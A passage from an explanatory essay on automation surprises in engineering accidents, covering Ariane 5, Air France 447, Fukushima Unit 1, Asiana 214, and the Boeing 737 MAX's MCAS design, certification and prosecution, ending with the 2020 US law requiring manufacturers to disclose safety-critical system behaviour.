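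The engineers could easily have written this declaration, because they had already identified the horizontal bias as one of the seven variables at risk. They needed to state only that the unit would shut down if the value passed 32,767 during the first 40 seconds of flight, and that they had assumed this would not happen. Wes Groleau, a software engineer at Hughes Defense Communications who took part in the same online discussion as Dewar, made the main objection, which was that designers will almost certainly leave something out of such a list. He therefore thought that writing one "might" have prevented the failure, where Meyer had said "probably".

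Somebody also has to compare the declared limit with the planned use, and in 1996 the limit and the trajectory were in different documents. In its statement of 23 July, ESA promised to follow all the Board's recommendations, including switching off alignment after lift-off and ending the automatic shutdown. It also promised a better exchange of information, in which equipment suppliers would report how their units behave, both normally and after a failure, and the system's designers would tell the suppliers how the rocket would use those units.

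## 2009–2013: Air France 447, Fukushima Unit 1 and Asiana 214

Unlike Ariane 5, airliners have pilots, and by the 1990s computers did so much of the flying that pilots had to know what the computers would do in each situation. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, researchers at Ohio State University, tested how well pilots knew this. Their findings anticipated three accidents in which automatic equipment worked as designed but surprised the people relying on it: the crash of Air France 447 in 2009, the loss of cooling at Fukushima Unit 1 in 2011 and the crash of Asiana 214 in 2013.

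### Twenty pilots in a simulator

The flight management system of a Boeing 737-300 steers the aircraft and controls its speed to meet targets that the pilots enter. It has many modes and can switch between them without a command, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, reported a test of 20 airline pilots. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, with an average of about 1,000 hours in cockpits of this type, and six were finishing their training on it.

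Each pilot flew a simulated hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers included tasks and failures chosen using their earlier survey of pilots and observations of training. An observer recorded what the pilot did and asked questions during quiet periods.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with each routine task, such as changing the route. More than 14 had trouble with each of seven less familiar tasks. In one of these, the researchers asked how the pilot would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers, keeps pushing them towards takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they advance again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection, though three of them remembered it when asked directly. Only three pilots gave the right procedure unprompted and knew the reason for it.

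The researchers also disabled the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared, and a few pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display.

The trainees did markedly worse than the experienced pilots on only three tasks. Sarter and Woods thought that awkward situations came up too rarely in service for pilots to learn from them, and that the displays gave poor feedback when they did come up. Some pilots could recite a fact about the system but fail to use it in flight.

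The sample was small, all the pilots were volunteers, and many of the results rest on what they said they would do. Some pilots argued afterwards that they would have held the throttles back by hand. That would have worked, but Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the throttles to move would think of it in time.

### Air France 447: three probes in the same ice

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Investigators did not recover the flight recorders until May 2011. The fullest account is *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigator.

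An aircraft measures its speed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. A computer compares that with the pressure of the still air outside. The A330 has three probes, each with its own heater and each feeding a separate computer. At high altitude, ice crystals bounce off the outside of a probe but can enter the tube. If they enter faster than the heater can melt them and the drains can clear them, they block the tube and the calculated speed drops sharply. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

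The aircraft has three probes so that it can tolerate the failure of one. If one speed differs too much from the other two, the flight control computers discard it and average the rest. But all three probes were flying through the same cloud, so they could fail together. When the remaining two speeds also disagree, or the speed in use drops by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch from "normal law" to "alternate law".

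A wing stalls, or loses lift, when its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too large. In normal law the A330's computers limit that angle, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law removes the limit and leaves only a stall warning. Air France 447's crew therefore lost their airspeed readings, autopilot and stall protection at about the same moment.

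| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust. The captain's-side speed display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The copilot at the controls raised the nose, and the stall warning sounded briefly twice |
| About 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display became correct again, at 223 knots |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning began to sound continuously. The copilot selected full thrust and kept raising the nose |
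| About 2:11:42 | The captain returned from his rest. Within seconds the speed readings became invalid and the warning stopped, after 54 seconds. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 2:12:17 | The copilot lowered the nose. The speed readings became valid and the warning started again |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hit the sea |

### Why the stall warning stopped

If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the stall warning cannot sound. The designers wanted to prevent false warnings, because the sensors need enough airflow to give a true reading. Below 30 knots the computers also reject the speeds themselves, according to *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*, ATC Network's copy of a 2011 BEA note.

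This rule makes sense for an aircraft on the ground, but Air France 447 met its conditions in the air because it was falling so steeply. In the last recorded seconds, it was descending at about 108 knots and moving forward over the sea at 107, with its nose 16 degrees up. Air was therefore reaching the probes largely from below, which made the airspeed readings too low.

Under this rule, the warning stopped when the pilots raised the nose and sounded again when they lowered it, because lowering it brought the measured speed above 60 knots. Lowering the nose was the only way out of the stall, but a pilot who didn't know about the threshold could easily have concluded that it was a mistake. An angle-of-attack display might have corrected that impression, but the cockpit had none. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* points out that the pilots never mentioned the warning, so it is unknown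 whether the pilot at the controls was misled in this way.

The stall warning's cutoff can explain only why the crew failed to recover. It did not contribute to the stall, because the warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds while the copilot held the nose up.

The flight director, a pair of bars on the pilot's main display that show which way to move the controls, may have contributed earlier. Without valid data from at least two speed computers, the bars vanish, but the system stays switched on and its buttons stay lit. Once two speeds have agreed for about a second, the bars return without any action by the crew, in a mode that calls for a particular rate of climb or descent. The flight recorder did not store the bars' position, so the investigators had to reconstruct it. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012)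 gives one interpretation in its title. The reconstruction shows where the bars probably were, but nobody can tell how closely the copilot was following them.

### What the crew had learned

For a loss of reliable airspeed, Airbus told pilots to set a known nose angle and thrust from memory, with the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust off. Air France had split this procedure into an emergency drill, for when the crew judged that the fault dangerously affected the flight, and a longer procedure for when they judged that it did not. The longer procedure did not remind crews to switch off the automatic systems, so a pilot could have followed it and left the flight director on.

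All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. The copilots' original Airbus courses, on the smaller A320, had not covered this, and their A330 course taught only the differences from types they already knew. Both copilots had flown a session in alternate law, and the one at the controls had seen a demonstration of the stall warning. The BEA's list of their stall training contains no exercise in which the warning stops while the aircraft is still stalled.

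Alternate law and the airspeed drill were documented and, to some extent, taught. The designers chose the stall warning's 60-knot cutoff deliberately, but the crew's training seems never to have covered it.

Probe icing was already a known problem. Airbus and Air France had recognised deficiencies in the probes, and replacement began on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash, according to AVweb. The European certifier, EASA, had analysed earlier icing events and confirmed how severe they were, but had decided not to make replacement compulsory.

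### Would basic flying have been enough?

On Air France 447, the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and a pilot who had held the nose angle and thrust steady would probably have kept control. The copilot who was not flying noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The BEA's summary of the events that led to the accident has six items, and five concern what the crew did or failed to do.

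The BEA also compared reports from crews in 17 similar events. Pilots could survive the fault without knowing much about it, and some had set the nose angle and thrust first. But confusion like that on Air France 447 was common. Few crews used the airspeed procedure, and some were so sure the readings were false that a procedure for *doubtful* airspeed did not seem to apply. Many of those who heard the stall warning thought it inconsistent with the situation.

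The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry body, wrote that the Air France crew either thought the stall warning was false or mistook the shaking caused by the stall for a sign that they were flying too fast. According to the BEA, pilots came to fear excessive speed because their courses presented it as being as dangerous as a stall, although a modern wing produces so much drag at high speed that the A330 could hardly have exceeded its tested limits. Training had given the operators at Three Mile Island a similar fear of a full pressurizer.

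### Fukushima Unit 1: valves that closed when the power failed

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and then a tsunami struck the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear power station in Japan, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Unit 1 was the only reactor there with an isolation condenser, which draws steam from the reactor, condenses it in a heat exchanger and returns the water without a pump. It might have been expected to cope with a power cut better than any of the plant's other cooling equipment.

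The Japanese government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations reconstructed the events in *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*. The condenser had two independent loops, each with four motor-driven valves, two inside the reactor's containment and two outside. Both loops started automatically at about 2:52 p.m., six minutes after the earthquake. At 3:03 p.m. the operators judged that the reactor would cool faster than the permitted 55 °C an hour, so they closed the return valve on each loop. After that they used only one loop, opening and closing its return valve to hold the pressure steady.

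The pipes carried steam from the reactor out of the containment, so a break in them could have released radioactive material. The designers fitted a circuit to detect a break by comparing the pressure on the inner and outer sides of a bend in the pipe. If steam was flowing too fast, the circuit cut off its own current, which made a relay close the valves. A failure of the circuit's power supply would also close the valves, even if the pipe was intact.

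The earthquake had already cut off outside power, and emergency diesel generators were supplying the plant. The tsunami flooded it at about 3:35 p.m., and within minutes Unit 1 lost its generators and batteries. The circuit lost its current, so the valves began to close even though the pipes were intact. The valve motors needed electricity too, which may be why the Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated that the valves were "almost completely" closed. It concluded that the condenser did not work from then on. In October 2011 inspectors found that an outer valve that had been open before the flood was fully closed.

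The closing circuit was a safe response to a leak, and the designers had to choose some response to a loss of signal. The response they chose disabled the cooling when the reactor most needed it. Similarly, the shutdown rule on Ariane 5 was appropriate for a broken computer but shut down two healthy ones.

The operators had not yet realised that the valves would close. The lamps showing valve positions had gone out, and nobody could remember whether the return valve had been open or closed when the power failed, so in those first minutes the crew could not tell whether the condenser was still cooling the reactor. The pressure records suggest that the return valve was closed. Before the flood, the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, had counted on the condenser to cool Unit 1 if the seawater pumps failed.

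The circuit was part of the plant's design, but the emergency procedures did little to help the crew find it. The procedures did not cover a loss of all power, and they were written for operators who could read the instruments and work the control panel. Crews therefore had neither a written warning nor practice.

An experienced operator might still have worked it out from what had happened less than an hour earlier, when the loss of outside power cut the supply to the reactor's protection system and the main steam valves closed automatically as a result. The crew knew those valves had closed and could have asked whether others would close for the same reason. They needed no special knowledge to keep track of the return valve's position.

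If the crew had known the answer, they would have realized that the reactor had no cooling and that they needed to hurry to get water into it by other means. Knowing would not have restored the condenser, because they could not move the valves from the dead control panel, and nobody could easily reach the two on each loop that were inside the containment.

### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that stayed in HOLD

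Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three people died and nearly 200 were injured. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, described the sequence in its *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01*.

The aircraft was too high on the approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change, a mode in which the autopilot heads for the altitude the crew has set. The crew had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode that leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the mode change.

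The 777's autothrottle could normally "wake up" and add power if the aircraft became too slow. William Bramble, an NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said that the pilot flying expected this protection, but that it did not work in HOLD mode. The pilot would have regained speed control if the crew had switched off both flight directors together, as Asiana's procedures required, but AIN's *Asiana 214* reported that they were never both off at the same time.

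The Asiana pilot relied on the autothrottle to push the levers forward, but it did nothing. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's aborted-takeoff test had the opposite problem, since the autothrottle pushed the levers forward when they did not expect it to.

People who certified aircraft had been surprised before him. In 2011 Eugene Arnold, an FAA test pilot, was flying the Boeing 787 when he found that its autothrottle, which is similar, did not wake up in some modes. He thought it "a less-than-desirable feature", the Lincoln Daily News reported from the NTSB's hearing. EASA raised the same point after its own test flights that May. It accepted that the rules did not require the protection, but noted that pilots might find it inconsistent that the feature worked in only some modes. Boeing did not change the design.

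NTSB member Robert Sumwalt objected when an instructor called the behaviour an anomaly, because the aircraft was doing what its designers intended. He also cited the head of training at a large 777 operator, who told investigators, "I don't think it was widely known at all." FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reported the exchange.

Boeing had documented the autothrottle, unlike MCAS, the automatic nose-down function that it left out of the 737 MAX pilots' manuals. But a reader could easily miss the exception to the autothrottle's speed control. The Christian Science Monitor's *NTSB* reported the board's conclusion that Boeing's training materials failed to make clear when the autothrottle would not maintain speed. The 777 training manual included a demonstration of the aircraft's stall protection, and a pilot who had only seen the protection work had good reason to expect it every time.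 The NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing to add the circumstances in which the autothrottle gives no low-speed protection.

The case against the crew is stronger for Asiana 214 than for Air France 447, because the Asiana pilots' instruments worked and they were making a visual approach. Bob Myers, Boeing's chief of flight deck engineering, told the hearing that worried pilots could quickly switch from the automatic system to flying by hand. Asiana conceded that the crew had failed to monitor their speed and to abandon the landing, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. The NTSB blamed the crash on the crew's mismanagement and listed the autothrottle's complexity and Boeing's training materials as contributing factors. *Operational Factors*, the NTSB's slides on the approach, adds that the pilot flying did not call out his change of mode. A callout would have given his colleagues,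 one of whom was busy with the flaps, a chance to question the change.

Any pilot watching the airspeed would have added power, even without knowing what HOLD meant. But the pilot flying believed that the aircraft was protecting against low speed, and the designers had provided a safety feature that encouraged this belief. Asiana argued that the low-speed alert, the remaining safeguard, came too late for an aircraft about to land, AIN (2014) reported. The airline wanted the automation changed. The NTSB also told Asiana to reinforce the standard callouts its pilots make whenever they change an automatic mode.

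## 2012–2019: MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was far too high, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly tilted the tail to bring the nose down, as Boeing had designed it to, until the pilots lost control. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and most MAX pilots first heard of it after the Lion Air crash.

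The most detailed account of how this happened is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it and harshly criticized both Boeing and the FAA, but they had some 600,000 pages of records and included Boeing's replies.

### New engines on an old airframe

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft in response. It decided to put larger engines on the 737, a 1960s design that sits low on the ground. To make the engines fit, engineers mounted them further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled at a large angle of attack. In a steep test turn that the FAA requires, the control column offered less resistance as the pilot pulled back, although the rules call for a smooth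 response. When small metal vanes on the wings did not solve the problem, Boeing turned to software.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots control the nose from moment to moment with the elevator, a hinged flap on the back of the stabilizer that moves with the control column. For longer-lasting adjustments, they "trim" the aircraft by tilting the whole stabilizer with electric switches or a hand wheel. The stabilizer is much larger than the elevator, and if it tilts far enough, the elevator cannot overcome it.

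Boeing had already used a system with the same name on the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as certified |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One at a time, though the aircraft had two |
| Movements of the stabilizer | One per activation | Repeated for as long as the sensor read high |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the column | Recognise the problem and switch off the stabilizer's electric motors |

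### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

Boeing originally designed MCAS for the MAX to act only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. It could tilt the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly close to a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing later told airlines that MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second. At that rate, the original 0.6-degree movement would have taken about 2.2 seconds, and the new 2.5-degree movement took about 9.3 seconds. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up, MCAS reset. About five seconds later, if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees again. If the pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabilizer would be 4 degrees out of place after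 four cycles.

Some Boeing engineers asked about MCAS's reliance on a single angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor. In December 2015, one of them asked in an email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures", but Boeing kept the single sensor. This engineer was also an authorized representative, a Boeing employee who checks designs on the FAA's behalf.

On 13 June 2016 a test pilot flying a low-speed manoeuvre found that MCAS was undoing his trim. Two days later an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. On 20 June another engineer wrote that he did not think the trim problem was a safety matter, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and gradually end up with the stabilizer far out of position. This is roughly what happened in both accidents. At a meeting on 22 June, participants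 concluded that other systems would react to a failed sensor, that MCAS had a small effect in comparison, and that it did not need to be redesigned.

Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated MCAS activations during development and judged them no worse than a single one. This is true only if the pilot fully reverses each activation's effect before the next begins. Boeing acknowledged in the same presentation that this reasoning was in an email and not in the formal certification records.

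### The four-second pilot

The severity grade Boeing gave to an MCAS malfunction determined how much protection the system needed, and the grade depended on how quickly pilots were expected to respond. Boeing assumed that a false activation would look like a *runaway stabilizer*, a known fault in which the trim motor keeps running, and that pilots would deal with it in about four seconds, as FAA guidance presumed.

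Boeing had tested an MCAS runaway in a simulator by November 2012. One test pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted to a runaway during a steep turn in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switches and found the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. The engineer who wrote up the session asked whether Boeing should grade the fault as hazardous, assuming pilots would be trained on the system and know about it, or as catastrophic, assuming some would not recognise the fault quickly enough.

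Boeing chose the lower grade. It recorded the ten-second result in six successive internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that anyone reported it to the FAA, though no rule specifically required Boeing to do so. Michael Teal, the programme's chief engineer, said he learned of the result only while preparing for his interview with the committee in 2020.

The ten-second figure matters because certifiers treat some faults that take pilots at least that long to counter as catastrophic, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The magazine gives the final grade as "major", but Boeing's own documents list the runaway as "hazardous", perhaps because they covered only steep turns. Neither grade required Boeing to connect MCAS to the second sensor.

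The redesign made the pilot's reaction time much more important. Under the old 0.6-degree limit, a single false activation would have ended before even a pilot who reacted in four seconds had responded. Under the new limit, the stabilizer moved 1.1 degrees in four seconds and kept moving for another five. Aviation Week reported that Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments for the new version.

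The simulator sessions were also easier than a real failure. On the MAX, a failed angle-of-attack sensor could corrupt the airspeed and altitude displays and set off the *stick shaker*, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The NTSB found in September 2019 that Boeing had analysed and simulated a false MCAS activation only on its own, without the other alarms that airline pilots faced at the same time.

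Little evidence supported the four-second assumption. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, looked for studies supporting the FAA's guidance on reaction times and found none. It noted that pilots in real accidents often took much longer to react.

### Why Boeing left it out of the manual

Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. The FAA grades the training for such a move from Level A, which may involve only reading, to Level E, which requires a full simulator or an aircraft. Boeing's target was at most 16 hours at Level B, which pilots can do on a computer. It had told airlines to expect that level of training, and in May 2013 Teal listed the addition of MCAS among the risks to the target.

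A few weeks later, a group of Boeing employees recorded their concern that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". According to an entry in Boeing's tracking database, every new term meant changing manuals and training, at a cost to Boeing and the airlines. The group decided to use the name MCAS inside the company and to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing 737 function that also moves the stabilizer automatically. An authorized representative agreed.

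The committee accepts that this description was technically accurate. Boeing correctly points out that the group had considered dropping the name MCAS altogether and decided against it, but this does not explain away the reason the group gave for its choice of words.

On 30 March 2016, the programme's leaders approved the MCAS redesign at a meeting scheduled for 8:00 a.m. At 11:16 a.m. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed an FAA official asking to remove MCAS from the crew manual and training material. He wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated only far outside normal flight. This reasonably described the first version, but Boeing had just extended the system to lower speeds. The FAA official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. In August the FAA provisionally set the training requirement at Level B.

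The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he sent the email. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the programme's general manager, thought somebody should have told him but were not sure anybody had. Forkner did understand how much money was at stake in the training requirement. He later boasted that he had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of simulator sessions.

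The committee's staff wrote in the report that it was difficult to know whether Boeing's omissions were deliberate deception or poor judgement. The accompanying press release, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), is worded less cautiously and lists a "Culture of Concealment" among its five themes. The evidence supports the report's wording better, because although Boeing wanted MCAS to attract little attention, the people who asked for its removal, approved the redesign and knew about the ten-second pilot were mostly not the same.

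### Managers, regulators and airlines

Teal approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had responded to it too slowly. He was responsible for the whole design, but the engineers reported to the heads of their specialties, not to him.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. Boeing says it mentioned the system to the FAA many times, described it as new, and repeatedly told regulators that it had extended MCAS to low speeds. FAA staff also watched the expanded version operate during flight tests. But Boeing had initially presented MCAS as a modification of Speed Trim that would rarely operate, so the FAA's engineers did not examine it closely. According to the international panel, the information went to groups that did not communicate with one another, and Boeing did not update some of the main certification documents after the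 redesign.

By November 2016 the FAA had also delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It at first kept approval of two safety analyses that dealt with MCAS, but delegated both in the months before it certified the aircraft in March 2017. FAA specialists wrote 88 "issue papers" on unusual aspects of the MAX, none specifically about MCAS. The international panel thought that a paper on MCAS's unusual use of the stabilizer would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

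At least one airline had some information about MCAS. In July 2014 Forkner and a colleague gave Southwest Airlines a 75-page presentation with two slides explaining that the system pushed the nose down automatically near a stall. The slides described the first, weaker version of MCAS. Southwest's pilots did not receive the information, and the documents Boeing later supplied to airlines no longer mentioned the system.

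Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that the manual was meant to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft, without details of every system. That is a sensible principle, since pilots cannot learn everything about an airliner. But leaving MCAS out relied on the assumption that pilots would treat a false activation as an ordinary runaway stabilizer, and Boeing had seen a reason to doubt that in its own simulator.

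### The alert that needed an optional extra

Boeing intended every MAX to display an "AOA DISAGREE" warning if the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The warning did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft, and Boeing did not know this for two years.

The fault came from a fix for another problem. Some airlines paid extra for a dial showing the angle of attack. Boeing first told its software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, to link the alert to this dial, then in November 2014 told it not to. In 2015 Boeing noticed that the alert could appear even when one sensor was supplying no valid data. Collins fixed this by having the software check that the dial was on display before showing the alert, so aircraft without the dial could never show it. Boeing's testers confirmed that the original problem was gone and accepted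 the change in July 2015. They were testing the fix, so they had little reason to check whether the alert still worked on aircraft without the dial.

Boeing discovered the fault in the alert in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered airline service. An authorized representative agreed to its plan to postpone a correction until 2020. The company prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it. It kept delivering aircraft and had delivered about 200 by the time of the first crash. In August 2018 it supplied Lion Air with a crew manual that described the alert as working and did not mention MCAS.

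Boeing maintains that the alert was not necessary for safety, and the FAA agreed that its rules did not require it. The FAA added that the alert had to work on every aircraft once it was part of the approved design. On Lion Air's aircraft, the left sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high, according to the Indonesian investigators. A disagreement that large would have triggered the alert, and the crew or the mechanics might then have suspected the sensor.

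### Three flights

The sensor was a second-hand part that a Florida repair company, Xtra Aerospace, had rebuilt and wrongly calibrated. A Lion Air mechanic fitted it in Bali on 28 October 2018. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, told the crew to use the two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motors, and they landed safely. In the maintenance log the captain reported airspeed and altitude warnings and a control system light, but did not mention the stick shaker, the moving stabilizer or the switches.

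This precursor event involved the same fault on the same aircraft less than a day before the crash, and the next crew did not learn how the previous crew had survived it.

| Flight | Activations | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Repeated | Cut power to the stabilizer on the third pilot's advice and trimmed by hand | Landed in Jakarta |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | More than 20 | Fought the movements without using the cutout switches | Crashed 13 minutes after takeoff; 189 died |
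| Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 | Four | Used the switches, could not turn the hand wheel, restored power | Crashed six minutes after takeoff; 157 died |

On Flight 610, MCAS activated at least once every 18 seconds on average for about six minutes. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the control column became "too heavy" to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

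The Ethiopian crew came closer to following the expected procedure. They cut power to the motors, as Boeing had assumed pilots would, but by then the stabilizer was far out of position and the force of the air made the hand wheel very hard to turn. According to Aviation Week, they switched the motors back on to try to raise the nose electrically, but MCAS was still receiving the false reading and pushed it down again. The procedure worked only if the crew used it early or had already corrected most of the stabilizer's movement.

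### What pilots learned between the accidents

On 6 November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both repeated the runaway stabilizer procedure without mentioning MCAS. The bulletin listed the AOA DISAGREE alert among the possible signs of trouble "if AOA indicator option is installed". This was the first hint to most airlines that the alert depended on an optional feature. On 10 November, after operators asked for more information, Boeing described MCAS to them by name.

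By then Boeing and the FAA had concluded that the software needed changing, but they judged the risk low enough that the directive would suffice while Boeing worked on the change. In January 2019 Boeing was still arguing to the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of training were valid. An FAA office started reviewing the certification that month. In its draft, the office found that Boeing had complied with the rules but implied that the assumptions about pilot reaction times were faulty. Managers were still reviewing the draft when Flight 302 crashed.

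The second accident happened four months after Boeing told airlines about MCAS. Earlier disclosure might have saved Flight 610, whose crew had no way to know what was moving the tail. The Ethiopian crew's experience suggests that disclosure alone was not enough to make the design safe. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. Congress passed a certification law at the end of that year, and investigators have since found other unexpected features in the MAX.

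### The case against the airlines and the crews

Some critics put more of the blame on the airlines. Lion Air had suffered ten accidents since 1999, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. A repairer had miscalibrated the sensor, and the airline's mechanic apparently failed to check it properly after fitting it. The photographs he offered as proof of the work showed a different aircraft. Better maintenance would have prevented the crash of Flight 610, and a complete log entry probably would have too.

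The argument that the pilots were to blame is weaker. In February 2019, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told members of the House committee that the Lion Air crash was a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance. The second crash came less than a month later. The two Lion Air pilots had more than 5,100 and 4,200 hours on 737s. The Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500 but had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator. His first officer had only 207 hours on 737s.

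The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights, including the one that landed, responded differently from how Boeing had assumed they would. A similar argument was made about Three Mile Island, where two crews at separate plants had made the same mistake. When several trained crews fail to behave as a designer expects, the expectation is probably at fault. The FAA advises manufacturers not to rely on pilots having exceptional skill, and Robert Sumwalt, then chair of the NTSB, said that companies selling aircraft worldwide had to consider how pilots everywhere would cope.

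The official investigators agreed that MCAS played a central part but weighed the other causes differently. The Indonesian report of October 2019 criticised the single sensor, the missing information and Boeing's assumptions, as well as the repair, the log entry and the crew's handling of the emergency. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, concentrated on MCAS and traced the false readings to an electrical fault in the aircraft. The NTSB thought instead that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor, and that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to how the crew managed the flight. Whatever made the sensor fail, one failed sensor should not have been enough to crash the aircraft.

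### The prosecution

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Prosecutors said that two Boeing technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on pilot training. Boeing accepted the prosecutors' account of the facts and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance.

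Prosecutors then charged Forkner with fraud. Their main evidence was a message he sent a colleague in November 2016, after seeing MCAS operate at low speed in a simulator. He wrote that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Two months later, he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another training document. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the expansion and that the government was making him a scapegoat. A jury in Texas acquitted him in March 2022.

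The Justice Department revived its case against Boeing after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, deciding that the company had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms that December. In 2025 the department agreed to drop the prosecution in return for further payments and safety spending worth about $1.1 billion. Families of the victims objected. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, writing that he disagreed with the deal but had no power to block it. The families said they would appeal.

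## 2020–2026: laws that require designers to disclose how a system behaves

In December 2020, a few weeks before the Justice Department charged Boeing, the US Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), which requires aircraft manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS. Regulators of reactors and medical devices had imposed comparable duties for decades, and since 2024 the European Union and several US states have passed their own for AI. These laws help much less when nobody has noticed a feature, as with the Therac-25's counter, than when somebody at the company understands it.

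### The 2020 aircraft law

An older FAA rule, proposed in 1969, still requires manufacturers to report certain failures, malfunctions and defects, normally within 24 hours. The list of reportable problems has hardly changed since the proposal. The duty begins when something goes wrong, so it gave Boeing little reason to describe MCAS while the system was working in flight tests.

The 2020 law covers normal behaviour as well. Under the section now in the U.S. Code, the manufacturer of a large passenger or cargo aircraft must give the FAA five kinds of "safety critical information":

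- the design, intended functions and failure modes of any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a flight control or changes the aircraft's path or speed;
- the same details for the autopilot and autothrottle, including how they show the crew which mode they are in;
- any failure or operating condition that the company expects, or has concluded, would be hazardous or catastrophic;
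- any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it;
- a safety assessment of the systems in the first two groups, and of anything else whose failure or faulty operation could be hazardous or catastrophic.

The first and fourth items describe MCAS almost exactly, and the second covers the autothrottle mode that surprised the Asiana pilots. The duty applies "notwithstanding" any delegation of certification work, which implies that a company cannot meet it by telling only its own authorized representatives.

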